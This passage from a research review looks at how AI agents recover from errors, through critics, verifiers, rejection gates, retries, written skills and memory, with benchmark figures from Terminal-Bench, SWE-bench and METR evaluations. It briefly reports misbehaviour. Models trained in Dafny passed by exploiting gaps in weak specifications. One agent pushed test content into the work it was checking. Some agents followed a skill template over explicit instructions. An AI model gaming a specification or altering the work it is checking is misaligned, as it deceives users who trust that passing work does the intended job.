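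Checking can also do harm when it changes the work being checked. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to set up a server that publishes two branches of a code repository as web pages. After a gate prompted Kimi to recheck its work, Kimi pushed test content to both branches and left it there, and the run failed. Zhang and colleagues told their critics to put any test files in a temporary folder and never change the work itself.

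### Where the critic's gain comes from

A critic sees the work only when the agent considers it finished, so it can't improve the first complete attempt. Any gain it causes must come from later changes, and most of that gain is probably recovery. But Zhang and colleagues don't break the gain down into errors caught, errors repaired and correct solutions spoiled. Calling the gain recovery also doesn't explain why the critic found errors that the agent had missed.

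| Possible source of the gain | Comparison that would test it | Did Zhang and colleagues make it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh context | A critic that runs the agent's own model, against the same model checking its work within the run | No |
| Another model's knowledge | A critic that runs the agent's own model, against one that runs a different model | No |
| More computation | The same extra spending on a longer run or on new attempts | Partly |
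| The content of the findings | Telling the agent only that the critic rejected its work | No |

Every critic ran Qwen3.7-Plus, which none of the seven agents used, so the effect of a fresh context can't be separated from the effect of a different model. Zhang and colleagues varied whether the critic could read the agent's trajectory, including its reasoning. On Terminal-Bench, critics that read it did slightly better (8.4 and 9.5 points, against 5.9 and 6.9), and on SWE-bench Verified there was no consistent difference. A critic can therefore be useful even if it has read the agent's reasoning, though it may still help that the critic didn't produce the work itself.

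For at least one reviewer, superior knowledge is unlikely to explain the improvement. Reviews by Qwen3.7-Plus raised Qwen3.7-Max's score on Terminal-Bench by 15 points, even though Qwen3.7-Plus costs about a sixth as much per input token, which suggests that it is the weaker model. It could still have some knowledge that Qwen3.7-Max lacks. Its score working alone on the same tasks would help to settle this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

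The rejection gates partly test whether extra computation explains the critics' gains. Agents spent more with the gates than with the critics but improved less on Terminal-Bench, so more work by the same agent can't explain all of the critics' gain there. It might explain all of the gain on SWE-bench Verified. Neither result shows what the agents would have achieved with a fresh attempt at the same cost.

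More reviewing also brought diminishing returns. On Terminal-Bench, average accuracy was 62.7% with one critic and one round of review, 65.6% with two rounds and 66.1% with four. Four critics reviewing the same work at once reached 65.8% and cost about a fifth less than four rounds. The second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

Individual runs show that a critic sometimes helps only by prompting a search the agent could have done alone. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. Its first pattern matched only dates that came after the address. A critic tested a line with the date first and reported the failure, and MiniMax fixed the pattern. In another run of the same task, a rejection gate returned only a message that the work was incomplete. MiniMax then tested a line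 with the date first, found the same bug and fixed it.

In a different task, Qwen3.7-Max translated a COBOL program into Python and found that both programs gave the same output on its own tests. The critic then tried a payment larger than the account balance. The Python version wrote a minus sign that COBOL leaves out, which made the record one character too long. Qwen3.7-Max reproduced the mismatch before changing anything. An agent that can test a critic's finding is less likely to act on a false one.

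### Visual and interactive work

Zhang and colleagues also built VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as making a playable game, a spreadsheet or an animated poster. Raters from a company data team compared each result with one the same model produced without added checks, and didn't know which was which. The net preference is the share of comparisons that the checked version won minus the share it lost.

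Initial instructions and reminders each lowered the average score by 3.2 points, and a request to recheck raised it by 2.7. The four critic designs raised it by 13.2 to 23.8 points, but much of that gain came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max. Critics raised its score by 71 to 92 points, while requests to check its own work changed it by less than 5. Without this model, the critics' average gains would range from about 4 to 13 points.

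A critic did better when the scaffold required it to look at the rendered result and, if the result was interactive or animated, to look again after clicking or waiting. This requirement added 2.6 points for critics that saw only the changes and 8.4 for those that also read the trajectory. A frozen animation can look fine in a single screenshot, so the critic helps here partly by making an observation the agent may have skipped.

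### Critics that run the agent's own model

If a critic running the same model as the agent also helps, the gain doesn't require another model's knowledge. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a Codex agent running GPT-5.6-luna a verifier that used the same model at the same reasoning effort. The agent submits claims as it works, and the verifier tries to refute them and returns any counterexamples it finds. One instance of the model lists the requirements for the final result without seeing the agent's work, so the agent's misreading of the task can't affect the list.

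The agent attempted each task once with the verifier and once without it. The table counts the tasks that it solved in only one of the two conditions:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved only with verifier | Solved only without verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (triggering known security flaws) | 50 | 11 | 3 |

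None of these splits is statistically significant by itself, though the last two come close. The combined split of 30 to 9 would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.001). In one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct value by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical check to detect. The verifier, which was the same model, used algebra to show that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it.

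This is good evidence that another model's knowledge isn't necessary, but extra computation could also explain the result. The verifier made runs take about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues didn't give the plain agent a similar budget. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the scaffold also sent the agent back to work up to three times if it tried to finish without the verifier's approval, much like a rejection gate.

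The verifier also makes mistakes. In a separate experiment on finished runs, it rejected a correct program because the program imported a standard Python module that the task hadn't listed. It also approved a wrong database repair because it treated the agent's repaired data as the correct reference. Using the stronger GPT-5.6-terra instead of GPT-5.6-luna on a few cases corrected some errors, but not these two.

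Some apparent false alarms expose faults in the benchmark. One program for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector passed the official tests. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program returned a wrong eigenvector. The benchmark score would count the verifier's rejection of this program as a mistake because the program had passed the official tests.

On SWE-bench Verified, the evidence for same-model critics is mixed. Tests from a separate instance of the model helped GPT-5.6-sol in the study by Tao and colleagues. In a later version of their harness study, Pan and colleagues added modules to an agent that ran GPT-5.4 mini, and a separate verifier running the same model made almost no difference:

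| Added module | SWE-bench Verified | OSWorld (desktop tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 44.4% |
| Separate verifier | 73.2% | 52.8% |
| Requirement to support answers with evidence | 75.8% | 47.2% |
| Stricter rule for accepting an attempt or retrying | 78.8% | 52.8% |
| Several candidate solutions | 71.4% | 47.2% |

The retry rule raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 5.8 points with hardly any extra agent calls, while the verifier doubled the number of calls and raised the score by only 0.2 points. The verifier gained more on OSWorld, 8.4 points, but that may be a difference of only three tasks. The OSWorld scores are all multiples of 1/36, so Pan and colleagues may have used 36 tasks.

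### Auditing every finished answer

A critic can also change the answer itself instead of returning its findings. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves existing scaffolds by proposing new components, testing them on a few tasks and keeping those that help. During development, the system tried auditors of this kind, which re-examined every finished answer, on two memory benchmarks: AMA-Bench, with questions about long records of agents' work, and LoCoMo, with questions about long conversations.

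| Auditor | Answers changed | Repaired or improved | Broken or made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer, AMA-Bench | 82 | 5 | 9 |
| Selected answers, AMA-Bench | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Every answer, LoCoMo | 22 | 2 | 6 |

Auditing every answer spoiled more answers than it fixed, even though the AMA-Bench auditor could consult the original records. Before the audit, about 30% of the answers on AMA-Bench were right. The auditor fixed about 6% of the wrong answers and spoiled about a quarter of the right ones. By the condition given earlier, an auditor with those rates would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 19% of the answers were right to begin with. On LoCoMo, three of the six answers that got worse replaced a correct statement with a hedge that the material couldn't confirm it.

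The more selective auditor examined only questions about counts and states, and was told to keep the answer unless the records contradicted it. It came out slightly ahead, probably because it raised fewer false alarms. These counts are all small, and the agents ran older or weaker models (GPT-4o-mini on AMA-Bench and Claude Haiku 4.5 on LoCoMo). A LoCoMo scaffold with two auditors also scored slightly higher overall than the one Vestrum kept (82.2% against 80.3%), but the two scaffolds differed in other ways too.

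Vestrum did keep checks that acted earlier. On AMA-Bench, one check compared each note with its source before storing it in memory, and repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. In UltraHorizon, where an agent must discover an environment's hidden rules, another check tested each proposed rule against all recorded observations before the agent could commit to it.

Parashar and colleagues then switched off these early checks in two finished scaffolds and left everything else unchanged. Few experiments measure a check's share of a scaffold's gain so directly:

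| Benchmark | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold | Improved scaffold without checks | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraHorizon (grid tasks) | 56.5 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 47% |
| LoCoMo | 71.5% | 75.1% | 73.2% | 53% |

Scores fell in all three repetitions on both benchmarks. About half of the improvement therefore depended on the checks, and the rest came from changes such as better notes and retrieval.

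Vestrum's results on programming were less favorable to critics than those of Zhang and colleagues. In its search on Terminal-Bench 4 Hard, Vestrum tried several reviewers of finished work and kept none. One that ran its own tests clearly improved one task, but made no clear difference across six tasks and used 3.2 times as many tokens. Another found real bugs without changing the result of any official test. When agents wrote and graded their own checks, the checks often repeated the assumptions in the code. Vestrum accepted a change only if it met strict conditions on cost and on lost tests, so a reviewer with a modest average benefit could easily have failed to meet them.

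### When the checker makes no mistakes

Formal verification removes most of the uncertainty about whether a program contains errors. A programmer specifies what the program must do, and a proof checker such as Lean confirms or rejects a proof that the program always does it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) compared scaffolds for this work using the same base model. Direct repair, in which the model revises its proof using Lean's error messages, solved 46.2% of a pilot set, while the full scaffold solved 69.2%.

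Both versions received Lean's check results, so better detection can't explain the 23-point gain. The full scaffold splits a proof into smaller goals, looks up definitions and earlier results, abandons approaches that make no progress and revises failed proofs. Some of these steps improve repair, while others add information or search, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Both scores are multiples of 1/13, so the pilot set may have had as few as 13 tasks. On VERINA, a larger set, a version that split up whole tasks and revised failed proofs solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks.

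Even a perfect proof checker can't check whether the specification describes what the user wants. When Tan trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language with its own automatic verifier, the share of programs that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some passed by exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of doing the intended job. After Tan removed the weak specifications and let the models revise their programs over several turns, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

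## Which errors the model could have avoided

A check or a critic can raise an agent's score by catching errors, but the higher score doesn't show whether the model could have avoided those errors by itself.

### A definition and four hard cases

An error is avoidable if the same model, restarted many times from just before the error with the same context, gets the step right in a high share q of the restarts. The threshold for q is a matter of choice, but one half is reasonable.

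| Error | q if nothing changes | What would raise q | Avoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip that the model makes in one attempt of ten | 90% | Nothing needs to | Yes |
| Use of a wrong tax rule, because the model never learned the right one | Near zero | A document with the rule | No |
| Code that reads a column called "price", when the file calls it "cost_eur" | Near zero | Opening the file | Not at this step |
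| A fault in a quick draft that the agent can test in a second | Low | Taking the tests away | Yes, but the agent had little reason to avoid it |

Whether an error counts as avoidable depends on where the restart begins. In the example of the misnamed column, an agent that hasn't opened the file can't know the column's name when it writes the code, but it could have opened the file one step earlier. If it opens the file in most restarts from that earlier step, the avoidable error was not opening the file.

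The probability q that a quick draft is correct has one value when the model has tests available and another when it doesn't. If the model's draft proofs are correct 20% of the time when it has a compiler and 60% of the time when it doesn't, it knew enough to avoid many of the errors it made with the compiler, and the compiler let it work faster.

Lucky guesses can also make an error look avoidable. An agent that guesses whether a comma separates thousands or decimals will be right in about half of its restarts, so an error should count as avoidable only if the agent's success rate across restarts is well above the rate expected from guessing.

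Errors are also concentrated on steps where q is low. Suppose a run has 90 steps that the model gets right 99% of the time and 10 that it gets right 20% of the time. On average, the model makes 0.9 errors on the easy steps and 8 on the hard ones. About 90% of its errors are unavoidable, even though 90% of the steps are easy.

### Running the whole task again

The cheapest test of avoidability is to run the whole task again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

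pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 0.3, pass@k is 66% for three attempts and 97% for ten.

This formula holds for a single task. It gives too high a figure when applied to a benchmark's average score, because extra attempts do little for tasks that the model almost never solves. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B solved problems 27% of the time on average, which would give a pass@10 of 96% if every problem were equally hard. Using the measured solve rate for each problem gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

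Luo and colleagues ran each model three times on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and for seven models they report how many tasks it solved at least once. From these figures we can work out how many failed attempts were on tasks that the same model solved in another attempt:

| Model | Average of single attempts | Solved at least once in three | Forecast if all tasks were equally hard | Share of failed attempts on tasks solved another time |
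|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 89% | 99% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 89% | 99% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77% | 88% | 99% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 79% | 87% | 99% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46% | 56% | 85% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38% | 51% | 76% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 37% | 60% | 14% |

GPT-5.5 failed 21.3% of its attempts. It never solved 11.2% of the tasks, which account for 11.2 percentage points of that failure rate. The other 10.1 points, or 47% of its failures, came from tasks it solved at least once. For the four strongest models, between a third and a half of failures were on tasks they had solved at least once, compared with a fifth or less for the small Qwen models.

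A model will fail all three attempts at some tasks it can solve, so the last column may be too low. A single success in three can also be luck. A successful run may even have made the same error as the failed runs and then repaired it, in which case the error wasn't avoidable. Luo and colleagues graded the first complete solution in most of these runs, so their data could show how often the first solution to a task was wrong in one run and right in another. They don't report this comparison, which would exclude most of the repairs.

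Iyengar counts 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 submitted systems resolved. When every system fails an issue, the cause is probably missing information, a faulty test or real difficulty rather than an avoidable mistake.

### Why more attempts need a good checker

An agent normally has to submit one answer, so a high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the right attempt. For their 2024 research on repeated sampling, Brown and colleagues released 10,000 sampled answers to each of 128 MATH problems. In Iyengar's analysis of them, at least one of Llama-3-8B's answers was right for 98% of problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%.

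Suppose a checker accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. An attempt is right and accepted with probability qt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − q)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

qt / (qt + (1 − q)f).

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, k. With more attempts, the checker is more likely to accept an answer, but each accepted answer has the same chance of being right.

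Take q = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.39. Then 27% of attempts are right and accepted, 27.3% are wrong and accepted, and 49.7% of accepted answers are right. If the agent submits the first answer that the checker accepts, and nothing if it rejects them all, the results are:

| Attempts | At least one is right | The agent submits a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 39% |
| 3 | 66% | 45% |
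| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% |

When the agent gets only one attempt, the checker lowers its success rate, because it rejects a tenth of the right answers and the agent has nothing else to submit. Iyengar also found this with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, which resolved 32.5% of issues in a single attempt but only 25.1% when a language model had to approve the patch first.

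The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that q, t and f are fixed for the task. If tasks differ in difficulty, the average limit is lower. For example, if q is 0.6 on half the tasks and zero on the rest, its average is still 0.3, but the agent could get at most 39% of tasks right instead of 50%.

These rates are close to the averages that Luo and colleagues measured for agents' own first checks. Their agents started with 32% of solutions right and ended with 57%. If the checks were equally reliable on every task, using them to choose among fresh first solutions would get at most about 52% right, however many solutions there were. The agents did slightly better than that, most likely because they repaired wrong solutions, though some first solutions only needed finishing.

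In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this limit on short programming problems. They used each benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. For several weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than the share of problems GPT-4o solved in a single attempt. These models could never have caught up with GPT-4o by making more attempts.

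They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does damage. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that experiment, even ignoring the expense of making them. Models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

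The rate f depends on the model as well as the checker. On one of the same benchmarks, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This difference may be why the stronger agents on Terminal-Bench detected a smaller share of their errors. It is compatible with the finding that a larger share of weaker models' accepted programs are wrong, because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. For example, if a weak model gets 10% of programs right and a strong one 90%, and the tests pass every right program, then at these rates 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

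Getting more verdicts from unreliable checkers doesn't always help. Iyengar compared one verdict from a language model with the majority of nine verdicts drawn from a pool of eight models. On difficult science questions, the majority raised the share of right answers submitted by up to 4.8 percentage points. On maths problems it made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers were each judged correct by at least six of the eight models.

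Even a benchmark's official tests miss some errors. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often passed the tests but couldn't be used as is, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. A value of q based on official tests may therefore overstate how often a model avoids every error that matters to a user.

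### Restarting just before the error

Restarting an agent just before its error follows the definition most closely. Researchers would find the step where the run went wrong, restore the files and the agent's context to how they were just before it, and run the same model from there perhaps twenty times. They would grade that step rather than the run's final result, because a restarted run can get the step right and still fail later.

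Replays by Luo and colleagues show that rebuilding the files is practical. Finding the error is harder, since people and models often disagree about which step was decisive. The restart has to begin shortly before that step, because any later the agent has already made the mistake, and much earlier it may take another route and never reach the step.

Twenty restarts also give only a rough estimate of q for one error. If 12 of them get the step right, the 95% interval for q runs from about 39% to 81%, so q could be above or below one half. Averages over a few hundred errors would be much more precise.

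Bang and colleagues came close to this design by restarting desktop agents just before an error, but they measured task completion rather than how often the agent got the step right. None of the studies discussed so far reports q for individual errors in long runs, so nobody has directly measured the share of repaired errors that were avoidable.

### Judging failures by hand

A researcher can also read a failed run and judge whether the failure was fixable. METR's elicitation guidelines separate "spurious" failures from real limitations. They list three signs that a failure comes from a spurious habit of the model: an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to recognize it, and it keeps recurring in the same direction. METR lets an evaluator who finds a spurious failure fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the failure and continue from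 there, or count the run as a success.

The failures METR calls "spurious" overlap with the avoidable ones, but neither category contains the other. If a bug in the scaffold cuts off half of the instructions, METR calls the failure spurious, but the model couldn't have avoided it without the missing text. Conversely, METR counts difficulty with arithmetic that must be done mentally as a real limitation, but a model that gets a particular sum right in nine attempts out of ten could have avoided the error in the tenth.

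When METR tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, they did no better than the best public model it had already evaluated. But METR couldn't confidently put an upper limit on their abilities, partly because many failures still looked fixable after it had adjusted the scaffold.

The available estimates of the share of failures that are fixable are informal. In a discussion of METR's later tests of o1, a commentator used a figure of 70% for the share of failures that were spurious. A METR researcher replied that METR defined "spurious" broadly, and estimated that about half of the spurious problems in earlier models could be fixed with little effort. Multiplying the two figures would make about 35% of failures easy to fix, but they refer to different models, and neither comes from a published count that checked whether different readers agreed.

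METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious, and may underestimate it if they make the opposite mistake. Evaluators also tend to read only the failed runs. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it reviewed failures and found seven faulty tasks. Excluding them raised the model's 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure "highly biased" because it looked only at failures. Reviewing only failures misses runs that succeeded through luck or a weak test.

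The rule for counting disputed runs can affect a score more than the model's ability does. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted runs with a flagged behavior as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Counting a run as a success is also one of the options METR's guidelines allow for spurious failures, though these runs weren't spurious failures.

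### Large gains from repair, small losses from a ban

The two central results so far seem to conflict. On Terminal-Bench, agents gained 25 points after their first complete solution. On SWE-bench, commercial agents lost about one point when they weren't allowed to run code.

One explanation is substitution: an agent that can't test its work takes more care with the first version. The points lost to a ban on testing are

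gain after the first solution with testing − gain after it without testing − improvement in first solutions.

Suppose that the ban also lowered scores on Terminal-Bench by only one point, and that agents gained nothing by rereading their work. The share of first solutions that were right would then have to rise by 24 points under the ban, from 32% to 56%. This would mean that the models could have avoided about a third of their wrong first solutions even without the ban, and that much of the apparent recovery was repair of drafts they wrote carelessly because they could fix them later.

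The other explanation is that the benchmarks differ. Testing may help the agent little on SWE-bench, in which case we can't draw conclusions from the ban about errors on Terminal-Bench.

The records of the ban experiment give only weak evidence that Claude Code took more care under the ban. Lin and colleagues found that it made just one edit in 66% of tasks under the ban, compared with 54% with unlimited access. It may have got more edits right the first time, or it may have had no test result to prompt a second edit. It also wrote roughly 18% more text per edit under the ban, since with unlimited access it made 2.8 times as many edits but wrote only about 2.4 times as much text. But it took half as many turns under the ban and wrote slightly less in each.

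Codex showed no clear change, making a single edit in 58% of tasks under the ban and 60.5% without it. On SWE-bench Verified, the ban removed about three test runs per task, but Codex used almost as many tokens, so it did other work instead, possibly more reasoning. On SWE-bench Lite, it used 14% fewer tokens under the ban. Lin and colleagues graded only the final patches, so their results can't show whether the first patches improved.

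The evidence for a difference between benchmarks is stronger. The two open models that Cim and colleagues tracked on SWE-bench Verified gained only an estimated 8 and 15 points after their first edit, even though both could run code. So the gain on SWE-bench is well below 25 points even when testing is allowed, and extra care isn't needed to explain that part of the gap. Extra care may help explain why banning testing lowered scores by less than 8 to 15 points, but so may the commercial models' greater ability.

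The ban would also affect scores differently on Terminal-Bench. Fixing a bug only requires editing a text file, but many terminal tasks require a compiled program, a trained model or a working server. An agent that can't run anything can't produce these, so its score would fall even if it never made a mistake.

Differences between the benchmarks probably explain most of the contrast. Substitution may be small on SWE-bench but large on Terminal-Bench, where a draft often takes little effort to write and is quick to test.

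### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate them, researchers could run the same models and scaffold on both benchmarks in three versions:

- The agent can run code throughout.
- The agent knows from the start that it can't run code, and the scaffold enforces this.
- The agent can run code until its first complete solution. The researchers replay the run to that point, switch off execution and let the agent continue.

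They would grade both the first complete solution and the final answer. On Terminal-Bench, they would use only tasks whose result an agent can write as text, and the grader would do any compilation or other routine step before running the official tests. A correct proof would then pass even if the agent had not compiled it.

| Result on these Terminal-Bench tasks | If agents take more care without tests | If the benchmarks differ |
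|---|---|---|
| First solutions when the agent knows it can't test | Much better than with testing | About the same or worse |
| Final score when the agent knows it can't test | Slightly lower | Much lower |
| Final score when execution stops after the first solution | Much lower | Much lower |

The difference between the last two rows measures how much extra care helps, because the agent finishes without tests in both versions but knew this while writing its first solution in only one of them. The measure may be slightly too low, since only the agent without the full ban can run code while it builds its solution, which helps it catch some errors before the solution is complete.

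The experiment could be small. With 89 tasks and three runs of each, the standard error of a difference would be about 3 points if the outcomes differed in a fifth to a third of pairs, and somewhat more if runs of the same task tend to agree. An improvement of 24 points in first solutions would be easy to detect.

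## Knowledge as a rival explanation of scaffold gains

Being more careful doesn't help an agent that lacks a fact it needs. Scaffolds may raise scores by supplying such facts, through search, documentation, memory, written skills or access to the project's files, and this is the main rival to error recovery as an explanation of their gains.

Almost every default set-up already lets agents read files and run commands, so what matters is how much further information adds to that.

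### Written skills in eight fields

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of skills, the reusable packages of knowledge that scaffolds can load. Eighteen combinations of model and scaffold attempted each of 87 tasks three times with curated skills and three times without. A skill could explain how to solve a kind of problem but could not contain the answer. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

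| Field | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 50% |
| Media and content | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 31% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 27% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 21% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 18% |
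| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 21% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 19% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 18% |

Skills added fewer points in software than in any field except mathematics, but they removed about the same share of failures there as in finance, office work and industrial systems, so software is less unusual than its point gain suggests. Li, Liu and colleagues think the fields that gained most depend on specialist procedures that models saw little of in training.

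One task was to identify stations at risk of flooding from river-flow records. Without a skill, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that described the US Geological Survey's standard method and listed the functions to call, they passed 68.5% of the time. The agents could run code in both conditions, but code that applies the wrong statistical method can run without raising an error.

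The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates how much skills help in ordinary use. Li, Liu and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills from the top quarter for quality. They also didn't compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length. Some skills include scripts and sanity checks, so part of the gain may come from saving the agent work or improving its checking rather than from new knowledge.

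Public software skills did much worse in *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study used a language model to derive ten coding tasks from each of 98 skills, then ran every task with and without the skill under four combinations of model and scaffold. The average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills clearly helped, two clearly did harm, and 92 had no detectable effect, although ten tasks per skill are too few to detect a small effect.

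The most helpful skill raised the score by 17.7 points by leading agents to use the configuration library that the tasks expected. Without it, half of the runs never added the library and wrote their own configuration code. The most harmful skill lowered the score by 17.0 points. When skills did harm, agents sometimes followed a skill's template instead of the task's explicit instructions. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) reports that 31 web-development skills lowered average scores by 1.3% to 4.2%, depending on the model. A general guide to a popular programming tool probably contains little that is new to a model.

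### Skills that the model writes itself

Li, Liu and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. One session inspected the task and, without solving it, wrote a skill. A fresh session then attempted the task with that skill.

| Scaffold and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
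| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

This result suggests that skills work only if they bring in outside knowledge, though the set-up had other problems that could also explain it. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers read, the agent never opened the skill. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes displaced work on the task. The clearest success came from a skill that listed the faulty components of the app the agent had to fix. The first session had found those components by exploring the app, so the skill did add knowledge, but by giving the agent answers to the task.

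### Tasks that require one piece of knowledge

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, built tasks that an agent can solve only if it has a particular document. Their method has four steps:

1. They write a short document containing private rules that nobody could work out from the task.
2. They write an instruction that never mentions the document, and check that the instruction and data don't give the rules away. They have automated this check for nine of the 15 tasks.
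3. They run the agent on the same instruction with and without the document. The instruction says to follow common conventions if there is no specification, so an agent without the document still submits an answer.
4. A program compares the answer with the exact solution.

In one task, the agent calculates the cost of a product made of nested parts. The document says to add 12% overhead at every level of assembly and to count a missing price as zero. An agent that picks another reasonable overhead rate gets a wrong total but no error message. Tian and colleagues conjecture that self-critique is unlikely to recover rules like these.

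Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, passed 51 of 75 attempts (68%) with the documents and none without them. On the parts task, it passed all five attempts with the correct document and none with a version in which the researchers had changed three rules. The zeros result largely from the design, so they show that such tasks exist but not how common they are. Tian and colleagues cite a less extreme case from τ²-bench, where a workflow manual for telecom support raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 34.2% to 51.8%.

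They kept a task only if Opus passed at least three of five attempts with the document and none without it, and a second agent, Qwen3.6-Plus in OpenCode, passed at most two of five with it. Seven of the 15 tasks met these conditions. They rejected three tasks because Qwen passed too many attempts, and five because Opus passed two or fewer even with the document. For those five, the knowledge was necessary but not enough.

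Qwen failed all five attempts at the parts task and all five at a contract-review task, even with the documents. Tian and colleagues then put the document and data for each task into a conversation without tools, using a shortened set of contracts. Qwen recited every rule they asked about and gave the right answer in all 20 conversations. It could therefore use the knowledge correctly, and must have failed as an agent for another reason, such as trouble finding files or writing the output in the right format.

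### Memory for office software

*VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gave a memory to agents that operate Word, PowerPoint and Excel by looking at screenshots and clicking. The memory began with notes from experts. The agents then did 50 practice tasks, and a language model added lessons from each run. People corrected or removed false entries, and the researchers froze the memory before testing.

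OpenAI's computer-use-preview model completed 9 of 36 PowerPoint tasks (25%) without memory, 17 (47.2%) with the expert notes and learned lessons, and 19 (about 53%) after fact-checking. Fact-checking therefore added only two tasks. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test the expert notes alone, so the notes' share of the gain is unknown.

The researchers also sorted the remaining failures across all three applications by cause. Their percentages are consistent with 41 failures with the unchecked memory, 16 of them due to missing or wrong knowledge, and 36 failures with the checked memory. Correcting the memory therefore prevented about five failures. The agent presumably still failed most of the other 11 tasks in the knowledge group, but for a different reason, such as a bad plan or a misplaced click.

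### When an error message supplies a fact

The lessons in that memory came from practice runs, so some of what the agent "knew" in the test was a record of its earlier mistakes. The same overlap can occur within a single run, as with the failed test on "3,50". Now suppose an agent calls an undocumented function with the layer name "metal 1", and the call fails. Two possible messages would have different effects:

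| Message | What the agent learns | What it can do next |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed" | Something is wrong | Look for a slip, or experiment |
| "Layer must be a whole number from 0 to 63" | Something is wrong, and what the function accepts | Correct the call |

A repair after the detailed message counts as a recovery, even though the agent could not have avoided the error without the fact in the message. After the vague message, the agent can also learn what works by trying several values.

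In *ZhuLong*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a real case of a vague error message. Their agent writes scripts for chip-design software whose functions are poorly documented. To delete some shapes, it passed an ordinary Python list to a selection function, which accepted the list but didn't properly select the shapes. The next call reported only that it had failed to delete them. The agent ran its code five more times, changing its test code each time, but never found the cause.

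A scaffold can save the information in a detailed error message for later runs. *I-PTC* (2026) describes a system that collects errors after each batch of tasks and adds a sentence or two to the documentation of each function involved. Information that helped one agent recover from an error then helps later agents avoid it.

### A test that separates knowledge from correction

To separate the two effects, researchers could give the agent the fact in advance and see whether the gain from feedback disappears. This takes four versions of the same agent:

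| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fact withheld | A | B |
| Fact given in advance | C | D |

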